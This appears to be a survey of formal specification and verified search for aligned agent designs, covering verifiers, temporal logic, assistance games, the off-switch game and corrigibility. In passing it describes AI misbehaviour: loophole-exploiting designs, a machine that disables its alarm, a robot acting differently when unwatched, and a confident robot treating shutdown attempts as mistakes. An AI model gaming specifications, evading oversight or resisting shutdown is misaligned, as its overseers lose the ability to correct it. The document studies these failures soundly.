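# Formal specification and search for provably aligned agent designs

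## What a search for provably aligned agents involves

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. Developers mostly work on it by training a system, testing it, and correcting the failures they find. But tests cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to look for. Engineers who build aircraft controllers or computer chips sometimes use a stronger method called formal verification, in which they specify mathematically what the system must do and then prove that it does it. The proposal covered here would apply this method to alignment. People would define mathematically what it means for an agent to be aligned, and a computer would search for an agent design that comes with a proof that it meets the definition.

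As early as 1995, Russell and Subramanian wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that researchers who define a property P hope to design a system that provably has it, and that P should be something people actually care about. Their own P concerned making the best use of limited computing power, which is much easier to write down than alignment.

### Leike's sketch of a lasting solution

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, outlined the whole task in a September 2022 blog post, *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* He saw two ways all future AI systems might turn out aligned. Alignment research could stay ahead of AI capabilities forever, generation after generation, or somebody could find a once-and-for-all solution that keeps working however capable the systems become. He did not know whether either was possible. The post sketches the once-and-for-all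 solution in four parts.

The search starts with a formal theory of alignment, precise enough that every statement about a system is either true or false and a theorem prover can check it. Leike wrote that the theory would have to cover tasks the human user can't understand, handle inconsistent and biased preferences, extend to many people and many agents, and either identify which part of a complex system is the agent or avoid the question. "We don't have anything like this right now," he wrote, and he wasn't sure how to approach it. The nearest existing work he could name was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows, but he thought it didn't meet most of these requirements.

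The second part is a process for eliciting people's values, because a theory of what it means to be aligned with people still needs those values as an input. Leike wanted the process to include all of humanity, give each person equal weight, and take place outside any technology company.

Leike mentions the search briefly in the third part, under a heading about techniques for training fully aligned systems. Most of the text there describes how far current practice falls short of that goal. He hopes that, given a formal definition of what solving the problem means, one could "automatically search the space of algorithms" for one that makes progress by that definition, including algorithms no human would have devised.

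The last part is a proof that the resulting system is fully aligned. For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Leike estimated that the theorem alone would be at least 175 gigabytes and that the proof would have to cover roughly 10^10,000 possible inputs. The best verification methods of 2022 could prove that tiny changes to an image would not alter the output of a small image classifier. Leike suspected that a workable proof would look more like interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Researchers would first understand every neuron, then use that understanding to write a far shorter proof.

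Leike guessed that the theory or the proof would be the hardest part, and was much less certain about the theory. The search depends on both, because the theory defines what to search for and the proof establishes when to stop.

His own work takes a different approach. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem and aims for a nearer goal, a model as good as people at alignment research. He measures progress by automated auditing rather than proofs. One language model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, and a third judges the transcript. He calls this metric very imperfect but the best available.

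### Designs, world models and certificates

An *agent design* is a program or policy that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. Russell and Subramanian separate the mapping from the program that computes it. The mapping gives an action for every sequence of observations up to the present moment, and the action may be null if the agent is still computing, so the program's speed affects the mapping. If a chess program would eventually choose the right move but takes 10^50 times too long, its mapping in practice is to do nothing. Russell and Subramanian point out that designers control programs, so a search has to run over programs too.

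The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. In its simplest form it has a set of states, a starting state, and two rules:

- next state = F(action, current state)
- observation = G(current state)

Real environments are less predictable than that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, in which the world model can return a set of probability distributions over what happens next. One distribution is enough for dice, but a set is useful when nobody knows the odds, such as when predicting what a person will do. The proof then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

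A *specification* is a precise statement of required behaviour or outcomes that every design either satisfies or doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues assign each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident, and the pair satisfies the specification if the number falls within a permissible range. A specification needs a world model to mention consequences ("never hit a pedestrian"). Otherwise it can only relate inputs to outputs ("never send the motor more than 5 volts").

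The procedure that checks a design against the specification is the *verifier*. It often uses a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof, that a terminating procedure can check. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a classic example, the ranking function, which shows that a program halts. The function assigns each program state a whole number that is never below zero and falls at every step. The number can't fall forever, so the program must stop. Finding such a function may take ingenuity or luck, but checking it only means confirming that the number falls. Dalrymple and colleagues stress this difference and argue that people need not understand the design or the proof as long as they can trust the checker, which may be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

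### Why a search can live with an incomplete verifier

A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only designs that meet the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every such design. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every design is sound and one that accepts every design is complete.

A verifier's two kinds of error have very different consequences for a search. If the verifier rejects a good design, the search has wasted one proposal and can make another. If it accepts a bad one, the search stops and returns a dangerous design with a certificate attached. More attempts make a false acceptance more likely. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one violating design in a million. An engineer who submits ten designs will probably never notice the flaw, but a program that submits a billion violating designs will get about a thousand of them accepted, and if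 good designs are rare, those thousand may be most of the accepted designs.

Some incompleteness is unavoidable, at least when the designs can be arbitrary programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows why with a program that receives a secret and is required never to leak it. The program searches for a certificate of its own compliance and publishes the secret if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would leak the secret, and the verifier would have accepted a violating program. A sound verifier therefore never certifies it. The program finds no certificate and publishes nothing, so it complies with the specification even though it cannot be certified.

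This makes it impossible to certify every safe program, but it barely hinders a search. An empty program also publishes nothing, and its proof is one line long, so the search can choose the empty program and ignore the other program.

Incompleteness is most harmful when a verifier rejects nearly every useful design. Proof methods usually give sufficient conditions for a property, and Abate describes the study of necessary conditions, at least for probabilistic programs, as newer and less explored. A search that relies on sufficient conditions will favour designs whose properties are easy to prove, and may find nothing even though a good design exists.

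### Propose, check, learn, repeat

In the basic loop, a proposer offers a design and a verifier checks it. If the design passes, the loop keeps it. If it fails, the proposer gets feedback, ideally a counterexample (a particular situation in which the design breaks the specification), and tries again. Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The proposer can use any method, including training a neural network on a finite set of sample points, but the verifier has to consider every point. Abate admits that pairing an imprecise learner with a strict checker is unintuitive, but reports that it works surprisingly widely. In *Fossil 2.0* (2023), a software tool of this kind, the loop retrains the network on each new counterexample until the verifier proves that none remain or time runs out.

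*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) applies the loop to whole policies. A learner tries to imitate an expert whose policy it does not know. The verifier checks each policy the learner produces against a safety specification. Policies that pass go into a safe set, however poorly they imitate the expert, and counterexamples from policies that fail go into another set. The learner then looks for a policy close to the expert's and far from the counterexamples.

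Language models now serve as proposers. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had one propose certificates, and where needed control policies, for 105 systems described by equations of motion. In one of their cases the state is a point in the plane. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a control policy and the function W = 1 − x² − y², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. Four conditions then had to hold:

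- the controls stay within their limits
- W is at least zero wherever the system can start
- W is negative throughout the forbidden disc
- W increases whenever the state is on the circle, so that the motion pushes the state back inside

Automatic solvers proved the first three conditions by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists. The fourth condition contains a cosine, and the only applicable solver reached its 30-second limit, so the condition went to Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core that checks every proof. A language model wrote two proofs that failed, read the error messages, and wrote a third that Lean accepted. The model could change only the proof, not the statement to be proved.

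Each candidate ends as verified, rejected or unresolved. "Unresolved" means that the search found no proof within the budget, and the system may still be safe. The full loop verified 81 of the 105 systems, compared with 63 for single proposals without feedback. Cao and colleagues also rechecked the output of earlier tools, some of which had relaxed the conditions to suit their solvers, for instance by ignoring a small region around the resting point. The earlier tools had verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but only 11 of those 19 certificates were valid under the exact conditions. A verifier can correctly prove a relaxed statement without proving the one its users intended.

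These examples show that the loop can be carried out, but they involve small physical systems with known equations, and proving stability or avoidance of a region is far from proving alignment.

### Three questions that people run together

No method can check every possible design for alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of computable functions, the acceptable behaviours, and calls it non-trivial if some computable functions belong to it and some don't. A universal alignment verifier would decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the function it computes is in the set. Rice's theorem implies that no such verifier exists for any non-trivial property. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds results for narrower classes of system. For example,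 verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. He grants that these are worst-case results, and that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify.

Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether one can find a design that passes, because whoever runs the search picks the programs. Given any verifier that always terminates, a procedure can list every pair of a program and a possible certificate, shortest first, and check them in order. It finds a passing pair in finite time if one exists and runs forever otherwise. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to arbitrary systems and also constructs an enumerable set of aligned ones, meaning a set that a procedure can list. The obstacle is time, because there are more strings of 300 bits than atoms in the observable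 universe, and an interesting agent needs far more than 300 bits.

Großmann's claim that alignment is "not solvable" is about guarantees across open-ended conditions of use. He accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. His argument from verification is strong against a plan to certify whatever systems companies build, but weaker against a search that can choose a design because it is easy to verify.

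An agent design that passes verification may still be misaligned, because the proof only establishes that the design meets the specification within the world model. The world model may be wrong, and the specification may be too weak. Weak specifications are already a problem in programming. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes software that generates C programs together with formal contracts, and warns that a verifier may prove a contract that is valid but nearly empty, with clauses about memory safety and value ranges but nothing about the task. A sorting routine that leaves its list unsorted could satisfy such a contract. The remedy is to also check the contract against the original requirement, but that requirement is in ordinary language, so this check can't be a formal proof.

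For alignment, the original requirement is also in dispute. Großmann argues that human values conflict, change over time, and may shift under the influence of the systems they are supposed to judge. He adds that individually aligned systems can still produce a harmful collective, and that extending the specification to cover the collective would move the problem without removing it. That seems right, though moving the problem to where people can see it and argue about it has some value.

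A search can also exploit any weakness in the specification. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that training models to be easier to verify can lead to degenerate solutions that exploit loopholes in a learned specification. Soundness does not prevent this, because a design that exploits a loophole does meet the specification.

### A machine that runs for ten steps

A toy problem puts numbers on these ideas. A machine runs for ten steps, and at each step it works either fast or carefully.

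| Way of working | Planned output per step | Chance of harm per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 units | 2% |
| Careful | 1 unit | 0.1% |

Harm ends the run. The requirement is that the total chance of harm, over the whole run, be at most 5%.

A design here is a fixed plan, made before the start, that assigns "fast" or "careful" to each of the ten steps. Two choices at each step give 2^10 = 1,024 plans, with planned outputs between 10 and 20 units. The table, together with the rule that harm ends the run, is the world model. The 5% limit is the specification, and a certificate could be a page of arithmetic calculating a plan's total chance of harm. With so few plans and such simple arithmetic, a verifier can be both sound and complete. The arithmetic can't establish whether 2% is the true rate for a real machine working fast, or whether 5% is an acceptable risk to the people standing near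 it.

The task is to find the plans that meet the requirement and, among those, one with the largest planned output.

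## Choosing a formal language for the requirement

The ten-step machine's requirement is one English sentence, which is enough for arithmetic by hand. A verifier needs a language with exact rules of meaning, and the choice of language determines which requirements can be written down. Some languages are for scoring single steps. Others are for stating requirements on a whole run (everything the agent does and everything that happens to it, even if it never stops), on the probabilities of different runs, or on how several runs compare.

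### Five languages

| Language | Form | A requirement written in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, summed over the run | R = 1 when the robot is at the target, otherwise 0 |
| Reward with constraints | Maximise the expected sum of one reward while the expected sum of another stays at or above c | Deliver as many boxes as possible, with at most one expected collision a month |
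| Linear temporal logic | Facts joined by *not*, *and*, *or*, *implies*, *next*, *always*, *eventually*, *until* | eventually target and always not obstacle |
| Probabilistic temporal logic | Temporal formulas inside an operator P that limits their probability | P≤0.05 (eventually≤10 harm) |
| Comparison of runs | A condition on every pair of runs | For all runs x and y that differ only in the secret, output(x) = output(y) |

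Reward functions usually go with a *Markov decision process*, a world model whose transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *Markov reward* likewise depends only on the latest step. A reward t steps away is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's value is the expected sum of these rewards. Values rank designs but don't accept or reject them, so a reward function becomes a specification only when someone adds a threshold. For the ten-step machine, if harm has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, each plan's value is minus its chance of harm, and the threshold is −0.05.

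A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a single run. The robot formula in the table comes from *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on training agents from logical formulas instead of rewards. The tutorial scores a policy by the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

Probabilistic temporal logic puts that probability into the requirement. The formula in the table expresses the ten-step machine's 5% limit, with "eventually≤10" meaning "within ten steps". The all-careful plan satisfies the formula because its chance of harm is about 1%, while the all-fast plan, at about 18%, does not. Producing a large output remains a separate objective, outside the formula. Formulas can also be nested, as in "P≥1 (always P≥0.9 (eventually≤5 home))", which requires that, at every moment, the agent has at least a 90% chance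 of being home within five steps.

The last row of the table is a confidentiality requirement, which is impossible to check from a single run. If a program publishes "42", it may have leaked the secret, or it may publish "42" whatever the secret is. Distinguishing the two requires a second run with a different secret.

### Safety and liveness

"Always not obstacle" is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. If the robot hits an obstacle, the record up to that moment proves the violation, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. "Eventually target" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. The robot may still reach the target however long it has wandered, so no finite record can prove a violation.

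Most ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a project page at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)". An agent that never lights the stove could satisfy the safety half alone, and one that spills water while cooking the pasta could satisfy the liveness half alone. The word "until" combines both kinds by itself, since "keep the door closed until the room is clean" prohibits opening the door early and also requires that the room gets clean. In theory, every requirement on single runs can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold.

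Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the pasta must be ready within thirty minutes, any violation is detectable at minute thirty. People usually have some deadline in mind, though they have to pick a number. The ten-step formula already has a deadline, but it limits a probability, so one harmful run doesn't prove a violation.

Confidentiality is harder to check. If the program publishes different values at the same position for two secrets, two finite records prove the leak. But if it publishes something for one secret and nothing for the other, an observer can't tell whether the silent run has stopped or is only slow, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* points out.

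### Requirements that no Markov reward expresses

A reward can express a requirement in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, one chosen policy only has to receive the most reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) observes that a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, and a search over programs would rarely find it either. Skalse and Abate therefore use the stronger sense, in which the reward should rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that a search might return.

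*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a very small task that no Markov reward captures. In one version, a robot alternates forever between a red room and a blue room. In each room it turns left or right, and both turns lead to the other room. The requirement is that the robot turn left in exactly one of the rooms.

The turns don't affect which rooms the robot visits, so each room contributes separately to a policy's value. Let a and b be the contributions of turning left and right in the red room, and c and d those of turning left and right in the blue room.

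| Red room | Blue room | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | yes | a + d |
| right | left | yes | b + c |
| left | left | no | a + c |
| right | right | no | b + d |

The two acceptable policies have a combined value of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair's combined value would be larger, so no reward works. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor or the environment's transitions doesn't help either. For a similar reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

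The reward lacks memory. If the state also recorded the robot's last turn in the red room, a reward could penalise the same turn in the blue room. *Reward machines* provide this memory with a small automaton that tracks progress and changes the reward accordingly. A temporal logic requirement needs no extra state: "(always left in red and always right in blue) or (always right in red and always left in blue)".

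Such cases also arose when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share of such sets tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an algorithm that finds a reward or reports that none exists:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it visits each state and takes each action, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
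2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and to beat every fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the result is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise report that no reward works.

Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be improved to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time. A series of these changes that leads from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one has to pass through the fringe, so policies beyond the fringe score no better than those on it. The algorithm takes polynomial time, but its input includes the whole environment and a list of every acceptable policy. Someone who already has that list has little need to search for an agent, so the algorithm is more useful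 for testing whether a reward is the right language for the requirement.

### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. A reward represents the preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

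- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1.

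The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic axioms of expected utility. They give every history a utility u, but that utility may depend on the entire past. The fifth lets the utility build up one step at a time. If history h follows step t, then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The two-room task breaks this axiom. After a left turn in the red room, the designer prefers a right turn in the blue one, and after a right turn the preference reverses. Multiplying a preference by γ(t) can weaken it or erase it but can't reverse it.

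Completeness is the axiom most open to dispute when the goal is to capture human values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, which would rule out any complete ranking.

Constraints violate independence, which implies that mixing a worse plan into a better one can never improve it. In the ten-step machine, a plan with four fast steps has an 8.3% chance of harm, which breaks the 5% limit, so the all-careful plan is preferable. Choosing between the two plans by coin toss gives an overall chance of harm of about 4.7%, which is within the limit. The average planned output is then 12 units, compared with 10 for the all-careful plan, so the coin toss is better.

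Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion in a different way. If a designer has several rewards and wants one reward that ranks policies the same way, that reward has to be a weighted sum of the originals. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out "maximise output, provided safety reaches this level", "put safety first and use output only to break ties" and "maximise whichever reward is doing worst". A heavy enough penalty for harm may still make the right policy rank first, but the designer has to find the right weight, and the ranking of the other policies will still be wrong.

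They prove a related result about caution. Someone may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and nothing. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces such a curve over all possible runs.

### Rewards that depend on the environment

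"You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back open, but not to use it. Skalse and Abate show that in any one environment some reward expresses this, for example by penalising every state with no way back. But those states differ between environments, and no single reward works in all of them. Linear temporal logic can't express the requirement either, because its formulas describe what happens on a run, not what could have happened. Branching-time logics can, with a formula such as "on every path, at all times, some path leads back to the start".

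This is less of a problem for the proposal than for ordinary reinforcement learning, because the verifier already has a world model and can compute the list from it. The problem returns if the world model allows a range of possible dynamics, or if engineers correct the model later. They would then need a new reward but could keep the same formula.

Discounting creates a similar dependence. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent with two routes to a goal. One is a gamble that reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise ends in a dead end. The other is certain to reach the goal eventually, but has only a small chance of doing so at each step. For "eventually goal", the slow route is better because it succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the gamble. But suppose the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, the discount factor is 0.99, and the slow route has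 a 0.001 chance of success at each step. The gamble then has more than five times the expected discounted reward. A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but the same error would occur with a slower route.

Temporal logic has its own drawback, which is that no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for every unknown environment after a number of samples fixed in advance. For example, a trap that holds the agent forever and a trap that releases it once in a billion steps look the same in any realistic trial, yet "eventually goal" can be impossible from the first and certain from the second. The guarantee is possible if the formula has a fixed time limit. Alur, Bansal and Zeng introduce these limits and practical solutions in an overview for *Communications of the ACM*.

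No formal language is best in every respect. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. Reward machines, linear temporal logic and rewards averaged over an endless run can each express a task that the other two can't. For instance, a linear temporal logic formula sorts runs into only two groups, so it can't give outputs of 10, 11 and 12 units three different scores. The most expressive formalisms include arbitrary functions from runs to numbers, which Subramani and colleagues suspect nobody can optimise in general.

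### Picking one, and noticing a bad pick

A sensible rule is to use the least expressive language that can still state the requirement. Rewards suit goals that can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and they have the best-developed learning methods. Small errors in the transition probabilities also change a discounted value only slightly. Constraints suit limits that should hold however much output could be gained by breaking them. Temporal logic is better for order, conditions and prohibitions, and people can read its formulas and combine them. Probabilistic temporal logic fits when zero risk is impossible and someone is willing to specify an acceptable probability of failure. Checking secrecy requires comparing runs, which takes much more computation because the usual method checks two copies of the system together, turning a thousand states into a million pairs.

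The usual symptom of a badly chosen reward is a high score for the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that earns a point for each box it shelves could take boxes down and shelve them again. Another warning sign is that engineers have to retune a penalty for every new environment, because they may be using the penalty in place of a hard limit.

A formula can be too easy to satisfy. A machine that disables its alarm satisfies "whenever the alarm sounds, eventually stop" because the alarm never sounds. A formula can also be too vague to learn from. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), a thesis summary, names coarse and under-specified formulas as a common limit on the approach. The AutoSpec tool in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, 2026) rewrites such formulas in more detail, with a proof that every run satisfying the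 new version also satisfies the old one. An agent may also learn one formula well and fail on others it never trained on. Guo, İşik and colleagues built the benchmark *SpecRLBench* (2026) to test this because researchers still understand little about it.

A probability limit is especially weak against a search, because a search for the largest output will tend to use most of the 5% allowance. Since the formula limits only the total, the search can put the riskiest steps at the moments when people are standing closest to the machine.

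## Defining alignment itself

The requirements in the examples so far were already known, such as a 5% limit on harm or a secret that must not leak. Alignment is harder to specify because it is a relation between a design and a person. The formula has to refer to what the person wants, or at least to what she can do when the agent goes wrong.

Researchers have tried to define alignment in four ways. One treats a person's reward function as an unknown that the agent has to learn. Another compares the agent's reward function with the person's. A third, corrigibility, leaves out most values and requires the agent to accept correction. The fourth and most ambitious describes entirely in mathematics how to locate a person in the world and calculate her values.

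### Learning a reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed the model now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ. The human sees θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior (a probability for each possible θ), which it updates as it watches the human. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over θ and chance events. One could turn this into a specification by requiring the robot's policy to come within some ε of that maximum.

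In one example, the human makes two items and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. If the human does this with the robot watching, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the human values them almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each to teach the robot, even though the reward includes nothing for teaching.

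Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The reduced problem may still be very hard, but it is exponentially easier than the general problem of planning for two agents with private information.

The least plausible assumption is that θ exists. The human must have a fixed reward function and know it, and the robot's prior must include it. The human in the example must also know how the robot will interpret a choice of one of each, which requires some earlier agreement between them.

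### When an uncertain robot keeps its off switch

Uncertainty about θ can give a robot a reason to let people turn it off, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U, and it doesn't know U. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. If p(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value U, the robot's three options have these expected values:

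- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[p(U) · U]

A rational human allows the plan when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Its advantage over the better of them is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) )

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without permission. Both are positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

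Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 4. Waiting is worth 8, because the human stops the plan in the bad case.

The result depends on the human's competence. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting only if e is below one third. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, waiting is better only if e is below about 2%. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and argue by way of example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

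The human's decision also has to depend on U. If she presses the switch at random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic because it modelled the human as an irrational player. The original also calculated the robot's best action only for normally distributed beliefs and one particular model of human error. Their analysis allows arbitrary beliefs and assumptions about irrationality, but the robot's incentive to wait still comes from uncertainty, so it shrinks as the robot learns. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right reward, but if its prior left that reward out, the robot may become confident in a wrong one and treat the human's attempt to stop it as a mistake.

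### A short test for a shared reward

An assistance game gives the robot a reason to learn the human's reward but provides no test of whether it has done so. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for such a test. They call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected reward under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible, so exact alignment means ε = 0.

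Their main theorem needs two assumptions. The robot has to be rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal for some reward function. Both reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same known features of the state, so that the human's is w · φ(s) and the robot's is w′ · φ(s). The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Find an optimal policy for the human's weights w.
2. In each state, take an optimal action a and a suboptimal action b. Calculate the expected discounted total of each feature after a, and again after b, following the optimal policy from then on.
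3. Subtract the totals for b from those for a to get a list of numbers d. Because a is better than b for the human, w · d is positive.
4. Repeat for every such pair of actions, and use linear programming to discard lists that the others make redundant.
5. Accept the robot if w′ · d is positive for every remaining d.

A robot that passes considers an action worse whenever the human does, so it never takes such an action. The inequalities have to be strict because, if they only required "at least zero", a robot whose weights are all zero would pass, even though it is indifferent between all actions and might do anything.

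An alignment test can be as short as two questions. In one grid world, a robot crosses an island to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each square of water. Any rational robot whose reward function uses the same features can be verified by asking whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water.

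The test is sound but not complete. Suppose the human likes actions a and b equally and dislikes c, while the robot prefers a to c and c to b. The robot always chooses a, so it is aligned, but it fails the comparison of b with c. As with other incomplete verifiers, a search could try another design when the test rejects one.

Asking a robot only what it would do in particular states can't establish exact alignment, because it might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues offer heuristics for that case. They also consider people who can't write down their reward function but can compare examples. In a driving simulation with an artificial "human", their best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy.

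Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. The features can be complicated, and a neural network could supply them, but the test can't detect a preference about something that is not among the features. For example, if a robot behaves differently when nobody is watching, and "somebody is watching" is not a feature, the theorem doesn't apply to that robot.

In an automated search, the verifier could read w′ from the design, so it wouldn't have to rely on the robot's answers. But it would have to prove that the design is rational with respect to w′, which is most of the work in a complex environment. It would also still need w, the human's own weights.

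### Corrigibility as the target

Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, argues against trying to write down all of human ethics, partly on the basis of complexity bounds showing that agreement takes more resources as the number of tasks and agents grows. He recommends a small set of values that people can easily agree on, such as keeping the agent under human control.

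In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out what this would involve in a paper called *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent should:

- shut down when asked
- not stop people from pressing the shutdown button
- not press the button itself or cause someone to press it
- make sure that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

Satisfying all five is difficult because an ordinary reward-maximiser loses future reward when it shuts down, and compensating it for the loss may give it a reason to shut itself down. According to Hadfield-Menell et al., the best result Soares et al. found was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman later built a safety layer that makes a utility-maximising agent corrigible, and proved that it works in a large set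 of "non-hostile" model universes. The agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, but in a hostile universe something may be strong enough to break it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five utilities and adds them up with decreasing weights. The table includes one set of weights that meets the paper's conditions, assuming the smallest possible nonzero impact penalty is 0.1.

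| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | Minus the expected change in whether the off switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, from 0 to −1 | 21 |
| Task | Usefulness of the outcome, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

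The proof for a single round compares worst and best cases. An agent that waits scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does the task as badly as possible. An agent that doesn't wait scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, so waiting is always better. Similar comparisons show that an optimal agent tells no lies and has no avoidable impact, and that differences in the task score affect its choice only after these priorities are met. This holds whatever the human and the agent each observe. By contrast, Nayebi cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information can make an ordinary reward-maximiser less willing to wait in an off-switch game where the human and the agent each see only part of the situation.

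Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, which normally means that no amount of a lower-priority value can outweigh a higher-priority one. It is a weighted sum, but it works like a strict priority ordering because the task score has a limit and the impact penalty can't be arbitrarily small.

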